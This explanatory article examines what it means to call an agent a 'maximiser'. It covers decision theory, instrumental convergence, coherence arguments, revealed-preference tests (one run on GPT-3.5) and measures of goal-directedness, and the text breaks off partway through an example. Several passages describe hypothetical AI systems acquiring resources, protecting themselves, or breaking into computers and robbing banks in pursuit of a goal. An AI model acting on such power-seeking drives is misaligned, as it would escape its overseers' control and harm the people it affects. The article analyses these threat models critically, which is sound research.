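# Agents That Look Like Power Maximisers: Defining Them from Outside and Whether Different Goals Lead to the Same Behaviour

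## Two senses of "maximiser"

In decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices relate to its beliefs and preferences, a maximiser is an agent that always takes the option it most prefers. An agent can be anything that acts, such as a person, a company or a computer program. People who write about power, especially the power future AI systems might gain, also use the word more loosely, for an agent that behaves as if it were maximising its power and resources, whatever its final goal.

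The looser use is informal and has no authoritative definition. A speaker who calls a company or a machine "a maximiser" may mean any of several different things, some about the agent's inner workings and others only about its conduct. Distinguishing them takes a few terms from decision theory.

### The basic terms

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Few choices lead to one sure outcome, so decision theorists describe an option as a lottery: a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

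EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The introductory article *Utility function* describes an agent that gives chocolate ice cream a utility of 8, vanilla 5 and no ice cream 0. An even chance of chocolate or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, so the agent prefers a certain vanilla, with its utility of 5. If the chance of chocolate rises to 70%, the gamble's expected utility is 5.6 and the agent prefers to gamble.

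An observer can work out such numbers from preferences, using a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with three holidays. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The observer offers the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the odds until the traveller no longer cares which. If that happens when Cardiff has a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. A scale from 1 to 5, with Bangkok at 4, would serve just as well, because only the relative distances between the numbers are meaningful.

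Utility represents an agent's preferences and is not a resource that the agent accumulates. A hermit who prefers to own nothing maximises utility by giving away possessions. Much confusion about maximisers comes from reading "maximises utility" as "acquires as much as possible", which it does not imply.

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it could meet. A chess policy, for example, specifies a move for every possible position. A policy has an expected utility, just as a single choice does, because it makes some outcomes more likely than others.

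A final goal, which many writers call a "terminal goal", is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. When someone buys a plane ticket to visit a sister, the ticket is an instrumental goal and the visit may be a final one. If the sister comes to stay instead, the person no longer wants the ticket.

### Four things the word can mean

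In the strict sense, a maximiser is an agent that computes a maximum. It uses its own utility function to work out the expected utility of each of its options, then takes the option with the highest.

A much weaker claim is that some utility function could represent the agent's choices. This requires only that someone could assign numbers to the options so that the agent always favours the one with the higher number. The numbers may exist only in an observer's description of the agent. Philosophers disagree about whether utility is ever more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes psychological realists, who think a utility function corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, from formalists, who treat it as a convenient way to write preferences down. A formalist who calls an agent a utility maximiser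 tells us nothing about how it works inside, and little about how it behaves, since any behaviour fits some utility function.

Or the speaker may mean that power is the agent's final goal, so the agent would still want money, territory or control even if they were of no further use.

In the other, looser sense, a maximiser is an agent that accumulates power and resources whatever its final goal. This sense describes the agent's behaviour and leaves open what its goal is and whether it calculates anything.

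Five familiar or much-discussed examples come out differently under the four meanings.

| Example | Computes a maximum | Some utility function fits its choices | Has power or resources as its final goal | Accumulates power or resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No; it compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating | Yes | No | No |
| Miser | Not necessarily; habit or love of money is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
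| Paperclip-making agent | Yes, by assumption | Yes | No; it wants paperclips | Yes, while more resources mean more paperclips |
| Chess program | Nearly, but only over moves on the board | Yes | No; it plays for checkmate | No, while chess moves are its only options |
| Household saving for retirement | Seldom; rules of thumb are enough | Yes | No; it wants a comfortable old age | Yes, for some decades, and then it spends |

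Every row has the same answer in the column on fitting a utility function, so that column doesn't help distinguish the cases. The last column shows that the miser, the paperclip-making agent and the household all accumulate, and the household's bank statements might look like a miser's for thirty years, even though the three want different things and calculate to very different degrees.

A chess program calculates very well but accumulates nothing, so a maximiser in the strict sense need not be one in the loose sense. Even saying that it "calculates a maximum" is partly a judgement from outside. A chess program need not literally find the move with the best chance of checkmate, but Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online encyclopedia entry from about 2016, points out that most people watching a modern program could not tell it from one that did. Anyone who could spot a systematic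 difference would know how to play better chess than the program.

### From paperclips to instrumental convergence

The paperclip-making agent is the best-known example in this literature. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He first used the example to argue that an artificial mind need not want anything that humans want. Later in the paper, the same agent results from a design mistake by well-meaning programmers, and it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not yet argue that other goals would lead to similar behaviour.

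The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in 2008, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include self-protection and acquiring resources. The transcript of his lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the argument in a form short enough to analyse.

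Omohundro's argument starts from inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. Other agents can exploit such a loop for profit. A system that can change its own design therefore has a reason to remove its inconsistencies, and in the limit it will behave as if it maximised the expected utility of some utility function. Omohundro then added that more space, time, free energy and matter help with almost all goals, so the system will try to get them.

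Before that last addition, "as if" has only the weak meaning that some utility function represents the system's choices. The hermit who gives the furniture away passes this test. To conclude that an agent will look as though it were maximising resources, we need the further premise that resources serve nearly every goal such an agent might have. Omohundro stated this premise in the lecture but did not prove it.

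Omohundro's favourite illustration, used in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. This gives it the instrumental goals of acquiring computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors. Its utility function doesn't penalise theft, so it has reason to break into computers and rob banks. The chess program in the table has nearly the same goal but accumulates nothing, because it chooses only among legal moves. Omohundro's robot chooses among actions in the world and can predict how they would affect its chess. The argument therefore covers only systems that can identify and take actions well outside the task.

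*AI prediction case study 5*, which reviews Omohundro's paper as a forecast, separates the weaker claim that a generic AI design *could* end up with these drives from the stronger claim that it very likely *would*. The review finds strong evidence for the weaker claim. It also notes that Omohundro puts all utility-maximising agents into one category and expects them to behave similarly. The stronger claim depends on this substantial assumption.

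Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea instrumental convergence and stated it more carefully. In his version, certain instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The candidates are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources.

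Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with no serious rivals might keep acquiring resources even if it cared only about what happens on its home planet. Once it could build self-copying space probes, it could gather more resources with very little effort and use them for stronger defences or for computers to plan the use of the planet. Even an agent whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips might never stop acquiring resources, since it could always use more to check again that there really are 32. This holds only if another check has no relevant downside and the agent has nothing better to do. Agents that lack the technology to gather resources easily, or that have equally strong competitors, may well find further acquisition not worthwhile. The claim of *unlimited* acquisition therefore applies to a special case, a very capable agent that has no rivals and can gather resources easily,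 and the general thesis is much more modest.

### Knowing the strategy without knowing the goal

If many goals lead to the same strategy, an observer may be able to recognise the strategy without knowing the goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an example in the Arbital entry. In it, travellers land on a distant planet and find a huge structure of metal pipes, crossed in places by cables that turn out to be superconductors carrying high-voltage current. The travellers would conclude that somebody built the structure, even though they have no idea what it is for.

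They would reason that the builders, whether they wanted cars, computers or something no human has thought of, probably had to move materials and energy from place to place. Rigid pipes are a good way to move materials, and superconducting cables are a good way to move energy. Many possible purposes would lead a capable builder to something like this structure, while a natural mineral formation would hardly ever look like it. So the structure is evidence of design, but poor evidence of what the design was for. Diamonds and paperclips are very different products, but the best way to carry energy to a diamond factory is probably also the best way to carry it to a paperclip factory.

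The travellers can draw the conclusion only because they know physics, have some idea of what efficient manufacture involves, and know what untouched rocks look like. They do not need any access to the builders' minds.

Yudkowsky also offers a half-formal definition of a convergent strategy. It considers every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that can serve as a utility function and that an agent could realistically compute. Each utility function has a best policy, which is the one with the highest expected utility among those an agent could find. A class of policies, such as all those that include gathering more resources, is a convergent strategy if it looks as though at least 90% of these best policies fall inside it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the threshold is arbitrary, and whether a class meets it is judged rather than calculated.

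Under this definition, X is convergent only if no policy outside X does better. A common mistake is to show only that X beats doing nothing. Paying $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco gets the traveller there, but so does paying $400. It is easier to believe that no outside policy does better when X is as broad as "acquire resources" than when it is as narrow as "mine them with pickaxes". Even then, the claim is about most goals and allows exceptions. For example, an agent that wants paperclips made without superconductors will not string up superconducting cables.

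Agents can converge on acquiring something without having a drive for it. Everyone on a commercial flight has a ticket, but that doesn't mean air passengers love buying tickets. Similarly, Yudkowsky writes that a paperclip maximiser "will act like it is 'obtaining resources'" simply because it follows the policy that it expects to yield the most paperclips. That phrase is a published example of the loose usage, or very close to one. The agent looks from outside like a resource maximiser, but resources are not part of its utility function. If they were, it might make fewer paperclips, because it would have a reason to keep steel that it could have turned into clips. The resemblance is also limited, since the agent would not normally tear down a working paperclip factory for its materials, as an agent under a standing order to acquire more resources might.

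### What the names bring with them

Bostrom objected that Omohundro's word "drive", though short and vivid, suggests an inner urge that people feel and sometimes resist. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of almost everything else a person wants, but nobody says that a typical adult has a drive to do it.

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have extended the complaint to much of their own vocabulary. "Reward", for example, is a technical term for a number that a training procedure uses to adjust a system. The ordinary word suggests something the system craves, so a reader can come to believe that the system has cravings without having seen any argument for it. "Agent", "optimal" and "power-seeking" have similarly suggestive ordinary meanings.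 These critics recommend replacing such words, at least in one's own thinking, with long, dull descriptions of what actually happens. Colleagues have answered that plenty of people use the words without confusion, and that one should object to bad inferences rather than to the vocabulary.

Both sides could agree to test an argument by replacing the word with the dull description and checking whether the conclusion still follows. "Maximiser" needs this test more than most words because it suggests that the agent has some internal quantity, compares its options by that quantity, and will never have enough of it. None of this is true of the household saving for retirement, yet it accumulates resources for several decades. If someone argues that a company will never stop expanding because it is a maximiser, the conclusion no longer follows once "is a maximiser" is replaced with "has accumulated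 resources so far, for reasons unknown". The conclusion might still be true, but it would need evidence about what the company wants and what further expansion would cost.

The loose sense therefore raises two questions. The first is whether an observer can define it exactly from an agent's conduct alone, without assuming that the agent has a utility function. The second is whether the convergence is real, so that agents with different final goals, or with no fixed goal, would in fact acquire power and resources. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for convergence mainly from examples and general considerations. Later writers have tried to test it, some by proving theorems about power in simplified worlds. Others, such as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow in *Instrumental Convergence?*, have used decision theory to ask what an agent would do if chance had picked its desires.

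## Why a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour

A utility function can be fitted to any behaviour, even a thermostat's. The easiest way to define the loose sense from outside would be to say that an agent looks like a maximiser if some utility function fits its behaviour. That definition would include everything, so it couldn't pick out the agents that gather power and resources. A simple construction shows why some utility function always fits.

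### The trivial utility function

Suppose an agent acts in steps. At each step it observes something and then does something. A history is the complete record of what it observed and did, from the first step to the last. The agent's policy, π, fixes an action for every partial record it could reach. We can now define a utility function on complete histories:

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π fixes at that point,

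u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π always produces a history with utility 1, however the world responds, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can do better, because no history has a higher utility. A policy that departs from π in only one situation, which comes up with probability p, has an expected utility of 1 − p. π is therefore the only optimal policy, apart from policies that differ from it only in situations that never come up.

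Suppose a creature lies on the ground and twitches left, then right, then right again, whatever happens around it. There are eight possible sequences of three twitches. A utility function that gives 1 to left-right-right and 0 to the other seven is one that the creature maximises perfectly. If the third twitch had gone left, a function that gives 1 only to left-right-left would have fitted just as well. After two twitches, both functions fit everything we have seen, but they imply different third twitches. Each function only restates a policy, so we have to know the creature's policy before we can write the function that fits it.

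Under the trivial function, a history in which the creature dies after two correct twitches is worth 1, the same as a longer one, so the function gives it no reason to stay alive or gather anything. By contrast, a creature that wanted to twitch as often as possible might collect food and protect itself, because a dead creature can't twitch.

There is an even cheaper fit. A constant utility function, which gives every history the same number, makes every policy a best policy.

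### The argument over coherence

The construction became important in a dispute about AI. Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent will lose things it values unless its preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility. Omohundro's traveller, who drives in circles between three cities, is a simple example of such a loss. Some writers argued that very capable AI systems will avoid these losses and so will maximise expected utility, which would make them goal-directed and therefore dangerous if their goals differ from ours.

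The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to this chain, and *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) sets out his objection in order to answer it. Any behaviour we could observe is consistent with maximising some utility function, so if we learn that a creature maximises expected utility, we learn nothing about what it will do, including whether it is goal-directed. Stretching "goal-directed" to cover all behaviour would rescue the inference, but plenty of behaviour is harmless, so goal-directedness in that sense would no longer be a reason for alarm.

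Grace takes Shah's "goal-directed" to mean roughly behaviour that looks goal-directed to us, such as acting similarly across situations and gathering resources. This is close to the loose sense of "maximiser", so Shah's objection applies directly to the proposed definition.

Decision theory puts no limit on what an agent may want. Grace imagines an airline that sells someone a ticket to Paris and then a ticket home, and claims to have pumped them for money. The traveller isn't worried, because they wanted to see Paris for a bit and come back. The theory also allows the twitching creature to have equally particular preferences about every twitch.

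Grace has two replies. The first is that we care about probability, and the objection is about logical implication. A coherent agent could twitch on the ground forever, but that doesn't make it likely to. Coherence can make some behaviour much more common without ruling any out.

Her second reply is that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent. Suppose the twitching creature, which she calls Alex, has real internal preferences that conflict. An observer can still fit the trivial function to its twitching. But if Alex can notice the conflict and change itself, it will, and its behaviour will change too.

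A more realistic case is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership with extra classes they can't attend. Perhaps the program's goal was exactly this sequence of purchases. But if its goals are a good membership and a low bill, and it weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to start weighing them consistently.

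Grace uses the example of two parked cars to argue that something inside a creature can correspond to preferences, as distinct from behaviour. The couple in one car is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stay parked for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the quarrel.

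She guesses that reform usually leads to a nearby, less conflicted version of the same agent. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to end up wanting an exact sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated, such as a ride on a dolphin. Since conflicting preferences waste effort, the reformed creature should also pursue its aims more forcefully. Few such reforms would produce a creature with Alex's apparent tastes.

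Nobody knows how strong this pressure to become coherent is. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), written mainly by Grace, lists the conditions an agent must meet before it reforms itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic enough loss to make the problem a priority, count that loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. Humans meet these conditions at least some of the time, yet Grace points out that hundreds of thousands of years have not made us coherent. A creature that has no preferences, only tendencies to act in certain ways, may not face this pressure.

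Her replies work better as a forecast about agents than as a defence of the definition, because they depend on what is inside the agent. An observer who has seen only two stationary cars still can't tell which couple is quarrelling.

Another reply is that a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. This excludes the twitching creature. We could predict its behaviour by modelling the whole world, working out the consequences of every possible twitch and selecting the one that the trivial function favours, but simply predicting that it will twitch again is much shorter and no less accurate. With a chess program, most of us predict better by asking which move would win than by working through the code by hand. A drawback of this definition is that the answer depends partly on who is predicting. For example, people who know little about computers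 may predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things.

Grace notes that Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agrees with Shah. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an outcome. The trivial utility function has to be defined over whole histories. If utility may depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, Omohundro's traveller is wasting fuel, since the trip ends in the city where it began, but if it may depend on the whole journey, the traveller may be driving because they enjoy it.

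Allowing only the first kind of utility function excludes ordinary goals. Someone who wants to play a piece of music right through will not be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing that they played the rest, yet a snapshot of the final moment might be the same in both cases. Nobody returns to exactly the same state, either. The traveller comes back to Memphis older and with new memories, so an observer who says that the traveller is "back where they started" must decide that these differences don't matter, and no theorem settles that. The restriction also still allows the constant function, because an agent can be indifferent between all states, just as it can between all histories.

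A more promising repair is to treat histories as the same outcome if the differences between them don't matter to any designer or user and don't affect any selection process. Nobody minds whether a creature twitches left-right-right or right-left-right, so these would count as one outcome, and no utility function could rank one above the other. The test could then rule out some behaviour, but only by relying on facts about what matters to people and markets, which the observer has to learn from something other than the creature's behaviour.

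### A result for every system

A mathematical result from 2025 shows that observing the creature in more situations would not rule out the trivial function. Even a complete record of its behaviour would show no special mark of agency.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting something by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) developed a mathematical version in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They represent a system purely by its outward behaviour, meaning the probability of each action after any sequence of inputs and actions. They assume an observer who knows all these probabilities, including how the system would respond to inputs it never receives.

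The observer then tries to explain this behaviour by describing an imaginary environment that includes a success signal. The description covers both the system's supposed beliefs about its surroundings and its supposed goal. If no other behaviour would give a higher chance of at least one success in that environment, the observer can consistently treat the system as pursuing that goal with those beliefs. This test doesn't depend on the real environment, so the attributed beliefs can be wildly false.

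Every system has at least one such reading. A system that never acts at random also has a reading under which its behaviour is the *only* best one. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), constructs this second reading much as we built the trivial function. In the imaginary environment, any departure from the system's actual behaviour leads to "doom", a condition in which success is impossible.

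Random systems can also be interpreted as maximising their chance of success, since we can always imagine an environment in which nothing they do affects it. But no such interpretation makes the random behaviour uniquely best. Suppose a creature tosses a fair coin to decide between twitching left and twitching right. If left succeeds 60% of the time and right 40%, tossing the coin succeeds 50% of the time, so always twitching left would be better. If both succeed equally often, tossing the coin does only as well as either. It can't do better than both because its chance of success is the average of theirs.

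McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Every behaviour is the best policy for some goal, so we cannot distinguish agents from other systems by observing whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal.

They do not conclude that all readings are equally good. They doubt that anyone will learn much by supposing that a real agent believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. Their framework cannot rank readings, which they count among its main limitations. They suspect the answer lies in the limits on what agents can remember and compute.

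Random behaviour can be uniquely best for an agent with limited memory. In a simple form of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have already passed the first. Always turning off leads to the wrong exit, and never turning off also fails. Turning off with a probability of one half at each exit succeeds one time in four, and no other method available to a driver without memory does as well.

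### When observed choices can fail the test

Economists test whether people maximise utility by inferring their preferences from what they buy, a method called revealed preference. Real buyers can fail the test. Paul Samuelson introduced the method in 1938, and Sydney Afriat proved its central theorem in 1967.

These economists faced the same difficulty. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function fits every possible set of purchases. Purchases can fail the test only because it restricts the utility function in two ways. Utility may depend only on the quantities of the goods bought, and it must rise when the buyer gets more of them.

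Two purchases are enough to break these restrictions. Suppose a buyer shops twice for tea and coffee. In each pair of numbers, the first is for tea and the second is for coffee.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Other bundle | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 | (2, 1) | 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 | (1, 2) | 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 |

On the first trip the buyer spent 5 on one tea and two coffees. The other bundle, two teas and one coffee, cost only 4, and the remaining 1 would have paid for a third tea. If utility rises with both goods, then u(3, 1) is greater than u(2, 1). The buyer could afford (3, 1) and took (1, 2), so a maximiser must value (1, 2) at least as highly as (3, 1). It follows that

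u(1, 2) ≥ u(3, 1) > u(2, 1).

On the second trip coffee was the cheap good, and the buyer could have had one tea and three coffees for the same 5. By the same reasoning,

u(2, 1) ≥ u(1, 3) > u(1, 2).

No function can satisfy both lines, so no utility function that rises with both goods fits this buyer.

Buying the same two bundles would be consistent if the prices were swapped. A buyer who takes (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1) spends 4 each time, when the other bundle would have cost 5. This buyer gets more of whichever drink is cheaper. The product of the two quantities is a utility function that fits both purchases.

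The general test looks for longer loops of the same kind. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over any bundle that cost no more at the time, and a strict preference over any that cost less. The data pass if no chain of revealed preferences that includes a strict preference leads from a bundle back to itself. Economists call this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

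Every maximiser whose utility rises with the goods obviously passes. Afriat proved the surprising converse. If a finite set of purchases passes, some continuous and steadily rising utility function fits all of them. He also reduced the question to arithmetic. The data pass exactly when we can find a number uₜ for each purchase t, and a positive number λₜ, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

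uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at those prices).

For the tea and coffee buyer, the difference in cost is 4 − 5 = −1 in both comparisons, so the conditions are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible if both λs are positive.

We can still fit a utility function to these purchases. The buyer may like to serve guests whichever drink is more expensive, in which case utility depends on prices as well as quantities, or the buyer's tastes may have changed between the two trips. So the purchases refute the claim that this buyer maximises a fixed and rising function of the quantities of tea and coffee, but no purchases could refute the claim that the buyer maximises some function.

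The assumption that more is better is harmless for groceries, but it causes a separate difficulty when the question is whether an agent accumulates. An observer who assumes that utility rises with every resource has already assumed much of what the loose sense was supposed to describe. A hermit who gives away furniture fails the test for wanting less, even if all of the hermit's choices are consistent.

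*Revealed Rationality* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment that also ran the test on a language model. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. They scored its answers with an index that equals 1 for perfectly consistent choices and is lower the more the budgets have to shrink to remove the contradictions. The tea and coffee buyer would score 0.8, because the contradiction disappears only when the budget of 5 shrinks to 4. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in every domain, better than human subjects in comparable experiments.

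That model is old, and the experiment used only two goods and fairly few budgets. Later work found that telling a model to play a role, such as a biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model and its version, and questions whether a prompt is comparable to a budget. Even a perfect score would show only that some rising utility function fits the model's answers to these questions, not whether the model would try to get a larger budget.

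### Whether capable agents must look like expected utility maximisers

The coherence argument can be restated as a prediction that no longer depends on inspecting behaviour. The more capable an agent is, the more closely its preferences will fit expected utility, because an agent that deviates will lose out. The introductory *Math for AI safety* (2026) still gives a version of this argument to explain why we should expect agents to be utility maximisers. It adds that developers usually train AI agents with a numerical reward, which explicitly encodes an objective.

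The mathematics behind the prediction is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy the four conditions below, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
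- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers B when that chance is low enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, then it still prefers A when there is some fixed chance that it will get C instead, whichever of the two it chose.

Critics have pointed out that this theorem connects the four conditions to a utility function but doesn't show that an agent which breaks a condition will end up worse off. That takes a separate argument, usually a money pump, which is a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences. Money pumps need assumptions of their own. Defenders answer that any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves out some of its assumptions, and that an agent no one can pump does at least have no circular preferences. Critics and defenders mainly disagree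 about the completeness condition.

Someone choosing between a career as a violinist and a career as a lawyer may prefer neither to the other. If they were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would make them prefer law. But for many people, a small bonus for either career wouldn't create a preference. They can't rank the two careers, so their preferences violate completeness.

The money pump against such gaps takes two trades. The person starts with the law career plus the £100 and swaps it for the violin, which is permissible because they prefer neither. They then swap the violin for the law career without the £100, which is permissible for the same reason. They end up with something strictly worse than what they started with.

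But they can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up the better-paid law career, they refuse the worse-paid one and keep the violin. This rule never makes them act against a preference, because they didn't prefer the worse-paid law career to the violin. The same holds for any agent that knows in advance which trades are coming, can reason backwards from the later ones, and has transitive strict preferences. Such an agent is safe from every money pump of this type without having to complete its preferences.

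No utility function defined only over the three careers can represent this person's preferences. This is consistent with the earlier result that some utility function fits any behaviour, because that result allows functions defined over whole histories, including which offers the person has already refused. A function of this kind can represent the person's choices as easily as it can represent the twitching.

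An observer who sees only choices may not notice when a person can't compare two options, because a person who has to choose will still pick one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forcing such a choice can make a fully rational person look only partly rational. The preference data that developers use to align AI systems generally have this problem, because the people who supply the data can't answer that two options are incomparable.

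Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, attacked the prediction at three points. One is continuity, for which no money pump exists. The nearest thing is an agent so averse to some outcome that it will pay a penny to avoid any risk of it, whether 10%, 1%, 0.1% or smaller. This may be odd, but each penny buys the agent a lower risk, so it never suffers a guaranteed loss.

Bales also doubts that capable agents will bother to make themselves unexploitable. A weakness does no harm if no one can exploit it, and swindlers mostly rely on lies and better information, which work just as well on an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Checking every preference against every other also takes computing power that the agent could use better elsewhere.

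A company board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the three vote, their board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards still decide this way even though companies face fierce competition, so the danger of exploitation must be small or voting must have benefits that outweigh it. Bales thinks the most we can reasonably conclude is that the risk of exploitation will push capable systems some way towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet. Grace's view is similar.

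Bales's last objection is that the prediction would be uninformative even if it were true, because the trivial utility function fits any behaviour. To predict what a capable agent will do, we must first limit the utility functions it might plausibly have. Bales suggests looking at how developers train current systems, or assuming that a successful agent's utility function will be fairly simple. Some measures of goal-directedness instead fix in advance which variables a utility function may depend on. Most such limits would allow a desire for paperclips and exclude a desire for one exact sequence of twitches, but the theorem gives no basis for choosing between the two.

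## Defining goal-directed behaviour by how well a goal predicts it

Unlike the trivial utility function, ordinary goals help an observer predict what an agent will do. Someone who knows that a neighbour wants to sell their house can expect fresh paint and an estate agent's sign. This suggests a stricter definition from outside, in which an observer may ascribe a goal to an agent when doing so improves predictions of its behaviour.

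### The intentional stance

The definition builds on the intentional stance, which Dennett (1981) compares in *True Believers* with two other ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, an observer predicts what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes the thing will do what its designer intended. People can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

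A chess position usually allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. An observer who assumes that the player wants to win can expect one of those moves, whether the player is a person or a program. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett's summary of his theory, counts anything we can predict and explain in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

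Dennett saw that this definition might count everything as goal-directed. We could describe the lectern in a lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match. The twitching creature's trivial utility function has the same fault.

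To measure goal-directedness this way, an observer needs something to compare the goal's predictions with and a way to allow for agents that pursue their goals badly.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. The system may be a device, which reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right", or an agent, which chooses actions that lead to a goal. The observer starts by giving each explanation a probability of one half, then updates with Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of whichever explanation made the observed actions more probable.

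Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which saying that it "wants" to reach the ground wouldn't explain. The network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so a mechanical description of it is very long, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

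In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation covers every rule that picks the next move from the last move and whatever is directly ahead. Under the agent explanation, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate, so Orseau and colleagues average over all possible rates.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 900 to one. On another trip, it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, yet the odds for an agent were nearly 100,000 to one. Despite the detours, this trip was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions would seldom have led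 there.

On another trip, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to another. Treating the triangle as a device explained this trip better if agents could never change their goals, but once Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes, treating it as an agent explained the trip far better. An agent without one fixed goal can therefore count as goal-directed, as long as it keeps each goal for a while.

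The method classified random movement as a device, with a probability of 92%, although neither explanation predicted the movement well. The comparison only shows which of the two explanations is better. The classification also depends on which rules and goals the observer considers and how probable each seems at the start, so two observers can classify the same triangle differently. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

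### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better than random guessing we can predict a policy's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a particular goal. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. How goal-directed is it, if its supposed utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it?

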